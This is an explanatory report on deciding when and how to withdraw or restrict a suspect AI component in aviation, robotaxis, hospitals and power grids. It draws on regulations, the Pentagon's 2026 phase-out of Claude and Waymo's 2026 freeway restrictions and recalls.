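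Suppose two defects each have an estimated risk of two deaths during the repair period, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.5 for the first and 0.1 to 40 for the second. Both estimates are below the guideline of three, but only the first defect's risk is reasonably certain to be below it. The National Academies recommend special care when a range crosses the guideline. The agency could gather more data or put more weight on other principles, such as safety margins and backups.

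The 737 MAX was a case of this kind. If the share of crews who would fail could have been anywhere from 1% to 50%, the reaction time could have been from 17 months to 10 days, and the correction planned for July fell between those deadlines. Simulator tests could have narrowed the range quickly. Until they did, the FAA could have relied on the longer deadline only by assuming the best case.

The review also found that the board judged urgency from just two numbers, the expected risk over the next 90 days and the time until the fleet would reach the guideline. Nobody outside the process routinely checked the analysis or the decision. The National Academies asked the FAA to write within 18 months a procedure for handling uncertainty, and to study independent review.

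The draft handbook recommends repeating the calculation with high and low values when an input is very uncertain, and gives human reliability as a typical example. But it advises changing only one or two inputs, and warns that setting them all to their worst values together could exaggerate the danger. It also tells engineers not to use deliberately cautious estimates, whereas EASA asks for reasonably cautious ones. The FAA has a point, because overestimating the risk from one defect can draw engineers away from a worse one. Combining the full ranges, as the National Academies propose, would avoid both problems because it doesn't require assuming that every input takes its worst value at once.

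### Setting a deadline for an AI component

The allowance and the cut-off also apply to AI, because neither depends on the kind of defect causing the risk. But an operator needs a target to start from. Aviation has one, while a hospital or robotaxi company may have to choose and defend its own.

Suppose a robotaxi company accepts 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes an hour from technical faults, and each car lasts 20,000 hours. The lifetime risk is 0.002, and a quarter of that, 0.0005, is available for defects. Ten episodes could each use 5 × 10⁻⁵. A company that updates its driving software every month may face far more episodes than an airline. If it faced 50, each could use only 10⁻⁵, and a fault that causes 10⁻⁶ fatal crashes an hour could stay in service for only 10 hours, compared with 150 for an airliner.

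Averaging helps airlines because mechanics correct aircraft one by one, so early repairs offset late ones. A faulty model usually stays in every car until the new version is ready, so this company has to correct the whole fleet within the average time. It should also stop adding cars while the model is suspect, unlike Boeing and its customers, who kept adding MAX aircraft.

The aviation formulas start from a known defect, but a suspect component may turn out to be sound. To account for this, an operator can multiply the rate by the probability of a fault, q, as in the break-even calculation. With the airliner's allowance, a q of 0.3 and a rate of 10⁻⁶ if the fault is real, the deadline is 500 hours. If tests confirm the fault after 100 hours, the deadline becomes 150 hours from the start, leaving 50. If they confirm it after 200 hours, the operator has already used up the allowance. The operator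 should therefore run the most informative tests first and be reluctant to plan around the 500-hour deadline.

#### When the rate is not constant

EASA's division works only if the risk per hour stays the same. *Reaction time evaluation for events governed by wear out processes* points out that the risk does not stay the same for parts that wear out, and proposes a different calculation for them. Its example is a piece of engine equipment whose failures follow a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for failure rates that change with age. With the values used in the paper, the chance of failure is about 1% after 100 hours but 8% after 200.

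A drifting model can behave similarly. Suppose the catastrophe rate is 10⁻⁷ an hour when staff first measure it and rises by another 10⁻⁷ every 100 hours. The table would give a deadline of 1,500 hours. But the accumulated risk after t hours is

10⁻⁷t + 5 × 10⁻¹⁰t²

and this reaches the allowance of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ after only about 460 hours. An operator that waited the full 1,500 hours would use more than eight times the allowance. If the rate might be rising, staff should keep measuring it and add up the risk already taken, instead of calculating a deadline once.

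The rate can also depend on conditions. The model that goes wrong in fog always has the fault, but the fault does harm only occasionally. Because a design error like this has no frequency of its own, the FAA has a rule that engineers use the frequency of the event that triggers it. For MCAS that event was the sensor failure, and for the model it is fog.

If fog is present for 2% of driving hours and all the risk arises then, an average rate of 10⁻⁷ means 5 × 10⁻⁶ in fog. Based on the average, the deadline would be 1,500 hours, but the rate in fog is well above EASA's cut-off. The FAA tells engineers to calculate the risk separately for flights with a known extra danger if at least ten such flights are likely. For the cars, this would mean taking them out of service in fog at once and using the ordinary deadline for clear weather, if one is still needed.

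#### Estimating the rate

Operators can rarely measure such small rates directly. When a failure has never occurred, the FAA divides 0.693 by the hours of operation to get the failure rate that would have given an even chance of seeing none. An estimate of 10⁻⁷ per hour requires 6.9 million hours without a failure. A thousand robotaxis, each driving 4,000 hours a year, would need about 21 months to accumulate that many, and each major update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

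The alternative is to count a more common event, such as a missed obstacle or a missed bleed on a scan, and multiply by the chance that it leads to a death. The FAA analysed the MAX this way, and the method has the same weakness here. If a hospital assumes that radiologists catch 99% of the model's misses when they actually catch 80%, the true risk is 20 times its estimate, and a deadline of 100 days should have been five. Radiologists may catch fewer misses because they have come to trust the model. The hospital should measure the catch rate with test scans that include known misses, before anyone needs it to justify keeping the model.

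The cut-off needs to be applied carefully where stopping the system is dangerous. EASA can order an airliner grounded without calculating the risk of the alternative, because an airliner on the ground harms nobody. If a ventilator controller is above the cut-off but its fallback is even more dangerous, the controller stays in use for now, and staff need to provide a safer fallback immediately instead of waiting for the calculated deadline.

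## Who can order removal, and by when

The law may set a different deadline from the one an operator has calculated, or someone else may be able to order the component out of service sooner. The rules differ a good deal between sectors. Most fixed legal deadlines are for reporting a problem. The company that makes or runs the component usually decides how quickly to stop using it, unless a regulator intervenes.

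| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Is slower or partial withdrawal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle defect rule | Manufacturer | A finding that a defect affects safety | 5 working days to report | Yes |
| US airworthiness directive | Aircraft operator | An unsafe condition likely to affect other aircraft of the type | Set in each directive | Only if the FAA agrees |
| California driverless permit | Permit holder | A finding that the cars are unsafe | Can be immediate | Yes, if the state chooses |
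| US medical device rule | Manufacturer or importer | Starting a correction or removal to reduce a health risk | 10 working days to report | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 20 | Provider | Reason to think the system breaks the Act | Immediately | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Reason to think the system presents a risk | No grace period | No stated exception |
| Montana's 2025 law | Deployer | Putting AI in control of critical infrastructure | None | No duty to remove |

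### Cars and aircraft

In US vehicle law, 49 CFR Part 573, *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, requires a manufacturer to report a defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days of determining that it is related to safety. NHTSA can also make that determination itself. The first report only has to identify the manufacturer and the vehicles and describe the defect, so a company can file it before it has developed a repair.

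The five days start when the manufacturer determines that there is a fault, not when its engineers first suspect one, which gives the company a reason to keep investigating. NHTSA can fine manufacturers that delay this determination too long, as it fined General Motors in 2014 over a faulty ignition switch.

After the report, the manufacturer has up to 60 days to write to owners. If it determines on Monday 1 June that a defect affects safety, the report is due on 8 June and the letters by 7 August. The manufacturer may not sell new cars with the defect in the meantime, but owners may generally keep driving theirs. NHTSA once proposed a five-day limit for notifying dealers, but instead required notice within a reasonable time, on a schedule the manufacturer submits, according to its 2005 notice *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*.

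This timetable suits privately owned cars that have to be taken to a garage. A robotaxi company can stop its whole fleet within minutes, but the reporting rule does not require it to.

Under 14 CFR Part 39, nobody may fly an aircraft that does not comply with an airworthiness directive. An airline cannot extend a directive's deadline itself, but it can propose a later date or another way of dealing with the danger, and the FAA may agree if the proposal is safe enough. The FAA can also permit a flight to a place where mechanics can do the work.

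States control driverless cars through permits. California's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit immediately if it finds the cars unsafe. On 24 October 2023, it suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, three weeks after a Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The department can also restrict part of a service, as it did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

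A state's order applies only within that state, even if the same software drives cars elsewhere. After one state's order, Cruise could have kept running its driverless cars in other states, but it paused them there two days later.

### Medical devices

The FDA's *21 CFR Part 806* defines a correction as a repair, adjustment, relabelling or similar action that leaves a device at its point of use, and a removal as physically moving the device somewhere else. This distinction made sense for pumps and implants, but software is rarely moved physically. If a vendor remotely disables an image-reading model, the FDA would probably class this as a correction, even though the hospital can no longer use the tool at all.

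The manufacturer or importer can correct or remove a device before reporting it, but must report within 10 working days of starting if the purpose is to reduce a health risk or to remedy a violation that may present one (eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*). Changes that only improve performance are exempt under eCFR's *Medical Devices; Reports of Corrections and Removals* (2024). A vendor that retrains a model to find more brain bleeds therefore has to decide whether the change only improves performance or also reduces a health risk. If it does not report the change, it must keep a record of its reasons.

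Recalls are normally voluntary, as FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)* explains. FDA scientists carry out a health hazard evaluation under 21 CFR Part 7, considering whether anyone has been hurt, which patients are most at risk, and how likely and how serious further harm is. The FDA then places the recall in one of three classes, with Class I the most serious. The evaluation covers the danger of keeping the device but not the quality of the fallback, which the FDA considers in separate guidance on benefit and risk.

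Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the FDA can also order a manufacturer to stop distributing a device that will probably cause death or serious harm, and to tell hospitals to stop using it. After offering a hearing, the agency can order a recall. But the recall cannot cover devices in hospitals if the FDA finds that removing them would be more dangerous than leaving them in use. At least for recalls, the statute therefore includes the comparison behind the break-even time.

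A hospital can still switch off a tool without a federal order, as the University of Michigan's committee did when it stopped its sepsis alerts in April 2020. If a device may have contributed to a patient's death, the hospital must report the death to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days, whether or not the device is still in use.

### Electricity

The most important rules in North America are the reliability standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which are legally binding in the United States. NERC's standard TOP-001 requires a transmission operator to keep its part of the grid reliable, either by acting itself or by instructing others. Power plants and local distributors must follow these instructions unless they physically can't or doing so would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. A control room can therefore stop using a suspect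 forecasting model without permission.

TOP-001 also sets a deadline for the fallback, because the operator has to assess the state of its grid at least once every 30 minutes. If it relies on an AI tool for that assessment and turns the tool off just after a run, it has half an hour to complete the next assessment without it. The operator also has to tell its regional coordinator about an unplanned loss of monitoring tools that lasts 30 minutes or more. If a control centre loses all its monitoring or control capability for 30 minutes or more, EOP-004 requires a report within 24 hours or by the end of the next business day.

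The cybersecurity standard CIP-010 covers changes to control systems. At the most important sites, staff must authorise and test a software change before installing it. They may skip the test in exceptional circumstances, which include an imminent or existing software failure. It is unclear whether a suspicion about a model counts as an imminent failure. A utility would be wise to test its stored earlier version in advance, so that it doesn't have to settle this question during an incident.

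TOP-001, EOP-004 and CIP-010 do not mention AI and cover a model only as part of the tools and software that operators use. This leaves control room operators free to act quickly, but no standard specifies how strong a suspicion must be before they remove a model.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets removal duties specifically for AI. It applies them to systems it classes as high-risk and divides responsibility between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

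Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires a provider that has "reason to consider" its system non-compliant to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider must act without waiting for proof, but it can choose repair over removal. The suspected breach could be a gap in the technical documentation of a safe model. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

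The European Commission's *Article 26* places a stricter duty on deployers. If a hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present such a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. Article 26 has no exception for cases where the fallback is more dangerous than the model.

The word "risk" may leave some room for interpretation. EU product law defines a product that presents a risk as one whose potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose. A hospital could argue that a slightly degraded alert is acceptable because it is still much better than no alert. No court has ruled on that argument, because the duty has not yet taken effect.

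Under Article 79, a national authority can also order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system within at most 15 working days if it finds that the system breaks the Act.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, they ordinarily have 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if it may have caused a death. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 73*.

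The infrastructure category may be narrower than it looks. The Act's definition requires a disruption to be "serious and irreversible", and the European Commission (2025) repeats this in its draft guidance. A six-hour blackout followed by full restoration of supply might not qualify, although it would count under another category if it seriously harmed someone's health. The draft would also leave most incidents in critical infrastructure to existing sector rules where these require equivalent reports.

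Article 73 also restricts repairs. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could spoil a later inquiry into the cause. A provider that rolls back a model should therefore save the suspect version, its settings and its logs first.

#### When the duties start, and what they miss

The EU has postponed most of these rules. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The provider's duties under Article 20 follow the same timetable. Incident reporting kept its original date of 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, but may have little effect until the other rules for high-risk systems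 apply. Most systems already in service when the rules start will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

These duties may never apply to some of the components in earlier sections. An AI system in electricity supply is high-risk only if it is a safety component, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed that term to exclude systems whose provider intends them solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency or automation. TenneT's GridOptions, which proposes ways to relieve overloaded lines, could count as a safety component or not, depending on how its provider describes its purpose. Driving software is also mostly exempt, because the Act leaves road vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws.

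### Montana's missing shutdown duty

Montana's 2025 law on AI-controlled infrastructure lost much of its removal duty during drafting. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) would have required deployers to have a fallback that could run the facility without the AI, test it, and review the plan every year. Before a full shutdown, they would have had to consider the disruption it might cause. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* adds that they would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time".

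Montana's legislature took out the shutdown requirement, so a utility could comply with Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) without being able to turn its model off. The statute only requires a deployer to develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework such as NIST's, and a plan written under federal requirements is enough to comply.

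The same law may make an order to remove a model harder to defend. Its main purpose is to protect a "right to compute", so state restrictions on the private use of computing must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions*, one such interest is ensuring that infrastructure operators develop a risk policy, but an order to stop using a particular model would presumably need its own justification.

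### The Pentagon's removal of Anthropic

In 2026 the US government ordered the removal of Claude, a language model that defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The cause was a dispute with its supplier, Anthropic, which refused to drop contract terms that prohibited the model's use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a supply-chain risk and would continue to serve the Pentagon for no more than six months. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) reproduces both statements.

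In practice, many civilian agencies had no phase-out. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services was disabling Claude when it told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". An operator should do that work before it needs to remove anything.

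The Pentagon's own deadline moved twice, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). Six months from Hegseth's announcement would have ended on 27 August. A memo in early March allowed 180 days, which moved the deadline to 2 September. A nearly identical memo on 2 April restarted the count and moved it to 29 September.

Passing the order down took much of that time. The Air Force issued its own instruction on 21 May, and its research laboratory formally notified contractors on 9 July, 98 days into the 180. The laboratory wanted a list of every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and complete removal by 1 September. Some contractors had heard earlier, but any that first heard on 9 July had 23 days to find every use. This could be difficult, because software companies build on one another's products and a user may not know which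 products contain Claude.

The March memo allowed exemptions. CBS News reported that only Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, could grant them, and that the affected systems included those for nuclear weapons and missile defence. To get an exemption, a unit had to show that the work was critical to its mission and that no viable alternative existed, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. According to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), Davies reserved exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances".

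As of 11 September, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, said the replacement was complete and had not affected operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir is a Pentagon supplier, so his statement is weak evidence of how well the new models do the work.

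#### Was there a danger to remove?

Hegseth used a law meant to keep adversaries from sabotaging national security systems. The law requires a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", but the California court found nothing in the record about which such measures the Pentagon had considered. The Pentagon had argued in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations. However, the court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. On 27 August it ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, though the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

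A federal appeals court in Washington reached a different result on 25 September, upholding a designation under a separate supply-chain law. It found that the Secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

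Anthropic argued that the Pentagon contradicted itself by calling the company a risk while requiring its services for another six months. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because keeping a dangerous component can be safer than removing it before a replacement is ready. But a phase-out chosen for that reason would normally include interim restrictions or extra monitoring, and an estimate of how long each replacement will take. The Pentagon set a single deadline for every system, from office chatbots to missile defence, which suggests that it did not base the deadline on each system's risk.

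### When duties collide

Grid operators have to keep electricity flowing, and from December 2027 those in the EU may also have to suspend an AI system that presents a risk. If the system balances the grid automatically, suspending it immediately at the start of the evening peak could cause the harm that both duties are meant to prevent.

Older laws often allow exceptions, as they do for airworthiness deadlines, device recalls and nuclear shutdowns. Under the US Federal Power Act, if an emergency order to keep a power plant running forces it to break environmental law, the owner is not liable for the breach. Article 26 of the AI Act has no comparable provision. Montana's bill addressed such conflicts in its shutdown provisions, but the legislature removed those provisions.

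Until regulators clarify Article 26, the most defensible course is probably to begin the handover immediately and finish it as fast as is safe. In its first message to the authority, the operator should say when the model will be out of use, why it cannot be sooner, and what limits apply until then. It should also ask its regulator about this before launch, because it can't expect an answer to a legal question during an evening peak.

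The other common conflict is between a supplier that can switch a model off remotely and an operator that is responsible for the service. The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might switch a model off this way, but had not shown that it could. Vendors that host their own models can do so, and Article 20 may require them to. It requires the provider to inform deployers but sets no notice period before the shutdown.

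The break-even example shows why notice matters. The hospital's repair will take four days, so keeping the suspect alert adds a risk of 0.024. Removing it adds only 0.014 if the hospital chooses when to switch. But suppose the vendor disables the alert without warning at two in the morning, and this raises the chance of serious harm during the changeover from 1% to 4%. Removal then adds 0.044, nearly twice the risk of keeping the alert. The vendor may still think it has been cautious, because it sees the danger from its own model but not the state of the ward.

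A contract can give the operator the control that CISA and its partners recommend by requiring the vendor to call a named duty officer and agree on a time for the switch, unless the fault is too dangerous to allow any delay. In return, the vendor needs the right to insist on removal by a fixed time if the operator keeps putting it off.

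## Restricting the component instead of removing it

An operator can sometimes stop only the suspect use of a component, as California did with Waymo's freeway driving. A restriction keeps most of the service running and usually involves a smaller handover than removal. But it leaves a possibly faulty model in control of part of the system, so safety depends on how reliably the restriction keeps the model out of the suspect use.

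### Ways to narrow the role

If the failures cluster in known conditions, the operator can stop using the component in those conditions. For example, a hospital whose image-reading model misses bleeds in children can stop using it for patients under 16. This does not help with faults that occur at random.

Capping the size or speed of the component's actions limits the harm even if nobody knows when the fault will appear. Suppose a model that balances a power grid may change output by at most 50 megawatts every five minutes. If it moves output in the wrong direction and an operator notices after 15 minutes, the error is at most 150 megawatts, which reserve power can cover. After an hour the error could reach 600 megawatts, so the operator should cap the total change as well as each step. The cap also slows correct responses. If a power station fails and the grid suddenly needs 500 megawatts,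 the capped model would take 50 minutes to supply it, so something else has to respond.

Human confirmation means the component proposes each action and a person must approve it. It suits slow, infrequent decisions, such as a change of dose every few hours, but it can't work for a car that adjusts its steering many times a second.

A stricter option is to let the component only give advice. People then do the job themselves and consult the model if they wish, which requires enough staff who still know how to do the work. This may amount to removal in practice, since Swissgrid's control room hardly used its balancing tool while the tool only gave advice.

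### Two tests for a restriction

Before relying on a restriction, an operator should check whether the dangerous conditions can be detected reliably and whether the restriction still holds when the component misjudges them.

The second check matters for the robotaxi that goes wrong in fog. If the car's own vision models are used to detect fog, a model that misreads fog may also fail to detect it, and the car would then keep driving when it should stop. A roadside visibility sensor doesn't have this weakness. Neither does the hospital's age limit, because the patient's age comes from the medical record. A rule against using the model on poor-quality scans would be much weaker if the model itself rated their quality.

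A car can also recognize a hazard without responding safely. In May 2026 Waymo recalled its software because, on faster roads, a car could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down without stopping (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). Suspending service across a whole region is cruder but avoids both problems. Waymo did this in the Bay Area during heavy rain on 18 November (CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026)) and again five days later, before forecast storms had arrived (ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026)). Using a regional forecast takes many safe streets out of service, but it doesn't depend on what any car detects.

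Someone outside the company can also set the boundary. California's 2026 rules let emergency officials electronically direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The cars still have to determine their location, but they don't have to detect the emergency.

For the hospital's deterioration alert, the benefit of a restriction depends on how reliably the hospital can identify the patients most affected by the fault. With the earlier numbers and a repair four days away, keeping the alert adds a risk of 0.024 and removing it adds 0.014. Suppose 90% of the harm from the suspected fault would fall on one patient in ten, those taking drugs that slow the pulse. The hospital could move only these patients to manual checks, with a tenth of the handover risk and of the extra harm from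 the fallback. If pharmacy records identify 95% of them, the restriction adds a risk of about 0.005. If staff rely on memory and identify only half, it adds about 0.014, the same as removing the alert.

### Why human confirmation can fail

Requiring a person to approve each of the component's proposals is less safe than it seems, because approval easily becomes a habit. If 99 proposals in 100 are sound, someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99% of the time.

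Time pressure makes this worse. If a grid tool makes 60 proposals an hour and each takes three minutes to check, one operator can check 20 and has to approve the other 40 unchecked or let them lapse. There is even less time on a freeway, where a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 300 metres while a remote helper spends ten seconds working out what is happening.

Even trained people with no such pressure defer to a model. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from those three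 cases, scores on them were about 23 percentage points lower. The trial was small, and doctors treating real patients can gather more information than a written case contains, though they also face more interruptions.

A high approval rate can mean that the model is good or that the reviewers are careless. To find out, the operator can plant known bad proposals, blocked from taking effect, and count how many the reviewers reject, as with the test scans for radiologists. If they reject 70%, confirmation reduces the harm from a fault by about 70%. For the hospital's alert, that would lower f from 0.02 to 0.006 and lengthen the break-even time from 2 days to 12.5 days. If they reject only 20%, the break-even time is still under three days.

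Several changes can make confirmation more effective. The operator can require it only for large or unusual actions, so that reviewers have time for each. Reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the model's. If nobody responds in time, the system can reject the proposal, provided that doing nothing is safe.

### The minimum equipment list

Airlines have long used minimum equipment lists to keep flying aircraft with broken equipment. A list names the items an aircraft may fly without, the conditions that then apply, and how soon mechanics must repair each item. The regulator approves a master list for each aircraft type. Each airline then writes its own, which may be stricter but not more lenient. Under 14 CFR 121.628, the US rule for airlines, the list cannot include equipment that is essential for safe flight in all conditions.

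The FAA uses four repair categories. Their time limits are in calendar days and exclude the day the crew recorded the fault. The last column gives invented equivalents for AI components.

| Category | Time limit for repair | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set in the entry for that item | Robotaxi's work-zone detection unavailable: no freeway driving, for a period fixed in advance |
| B | 3 days | Deterioration alert off on one ward: nurses check patients every hour |
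| C | 10 days | Solar forecast off: control room holds extra reserve |
| D | 120 days | Model that sorts non-urgent scans off: staff read them in order of arrival |

The conditions often exclude situations where the missing item would matter. US airlines generally may not send out an aircraft with a broken weather radar if thunderstorms are likely on the route. Dispatchers learn about thunderstorms from weather reports, so the restriction doesn't depend on the broken radar.

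The time limit stops a temporary arrangement from becoming permanent. The FAA can let an airline extend the limit for items in categories B and C, but not for those in A and D. An AI operator has the same temptation to leave a restriction in place indefinitely once staff are used to it, and could also set a time limit.

The airline list has to account for combinations, because two items that an aircraft can each do without may be dangerous to lose together. An operator of AI components would have to do the same. A hospital ward can cope without its deterioration alert if nurses check patients more often, but not if the staffing model is also switched off and the ward is short of nurses.

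This method applies only partly to AI components. The list covers equipment that the crew knows is broken and that mechanics have often deactivated before the flight, whereas a suspect model may keep producing outputs that look normal. An entry for an AI component should therefore specify which functions to switch off and which outputs to ignore.

### Waymo's freeway restrictions in 2026

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. According to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the first recorded incident was on 11 April 2026, when a car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more cars did the same on 19 April. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April. It restricted freeway driving until the company had put measures in place, including better awareness of freeway closures.

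On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, or both. The second failure is harder to prevent by restricting the software, because a car may drive into a work zone even after identifying it.

The committee restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. Waymo confirmed the pause two days later and kept serving city streets (FOX Business, *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). The day before the announcement, Waymo had suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather (SFist, 2026).

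Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June. According to NHTSA's acknowledgement letter (2026), the company reported it on 12 June, within the five working days that the law allows. The recall covered all 3,871 Waymo vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026), the federal filings still described the fix as "under development". The restriction let Waymo take three weeks to decide on a recall without exposing freeway workers to the fault.

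Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and finished by 29 June. The new software recognised work zones better, prioritised them more appropriately over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also got better at identifying planned construction and let remote staff do more if a car entered a zone. Slowing down limits the harm from some mistakes, but only if the car detects that it might be in a work zone.

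Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and brought riders back on 29 July, starting in Phoenix. Riders had to join an interest list and wait for approval, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area were to follow. Waymo limited the number of riders but did not exclude work zones. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes the company as saying it was resuming service throughout its area, "including areas with construction".

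On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic so a crew could clear debris. Dnistran describes the second incident as unrelated to the ban that followed, but a spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told the broadcaster KQED that it had contributed (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

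Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November. The agency called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" because cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and fixes after May. The order covers both the service and driverless testing, and will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems.

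The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped commercial freeway rides everywhere the same day, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) adds that the company continued freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. City service also continued. Limiting the suspension to freeways but applying it everywhere was sensible for a fault in shared software.

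Later in November Waymo filed two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, put the number of vehicles at 4,488, Waymo's entire driverless fleet. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported that cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, that there was no final remedy as of 28 November, and that the cars were staying off freeways in the meantime.

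### Was the freeway ban justified?

Waymo's best argument is its crash record. The company reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or worse. If ordinary freeway driving is that much safer too, a ban does some harm by moving passengers into cars with human drivers. Some riders reported switching to services such as Uber during the earlier pause.

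But the average is weak evidence about safety in work zones. Suppose Waymo's cars drive one mile in 1,000 in freeway work zones and have injury crashes there at ten times the human rate. If they had 83% fewer injury crashes than humans everywhere else, they would still have 82% fewer overall.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that constant changes to Waymo's software and vehicles also make it hard to draw firm conclusions from data on older miles. For example, Waymo began installing the June update, which was supposed to fix the problem, on 16 June. The crash figures end that month, so they include at most two weeks of driving with the new software.

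Waymo also reported no collisions or injuries linked to the closed-lane fault, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. That is reassuring, but after only 11 entries without a collision, the chance of a collision per entry could still be as high as about one in four, at 95% confidence, and road workers have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

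A narrower restriction would have let the cars use freeways but routed them around known work zones. It would have preserved more of the service, and it might have been enough if every closure appeared in a reliable database before crews put out the cones. But after two rounds of fixes, California had little reason to trust the cars to recognise closures missing from the database. A car can use a map to identify a freeway even when it fails to recognise the cones. The ban therefore passes both tests, although it also rules out many miles that the cars would probably have driven safely.

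The freeway ban also limits the car's speed. City streets have work zones too, but lower speeds make them less dangerous. With the braking figures used earlier, halving a car's speed from 30 to 15 metres per second cuts its stopping distance by more than two thirds.

Restricting the cars to city streets does not contain the fault with police hand signals, because officers direct traffic at city junctions too. The Machine Record cites a report that Waymo had already updated the software to fix that fault, so the safety of the city service depends on whether the update works. In the same month, NHTSA opened an investigation into an earlier Waymo update meant to stop the cars from passing stopped school buses.

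## Switching it off while the system is running

If no restriction can contain the fault, the operator has to take the component out of service while people are still using the system. How the operator does this affects the one-off risk of the handover, s in the break-even formula.

### The live procedure

An orderly removal has six steps.

1. Choose a moment of low demand, with extra staff present and no other work going on.
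2. Start the fallback in shadow.
3. Match the fallback's state to the present. It needs to know what the component has already done as well as what the sensors show. A controller that takes over an infusion pump has to know when the patient last had a dose, or it may give another too soon.
4. Transfer one unit, such as a single substation or ward.
5. Watch that unit for a period fixed in advance, against written limits.
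6. If the unit stays within the limits, transfer the next group. If it doesn't, return it to the component, which should still be running in shadow for this purpose.

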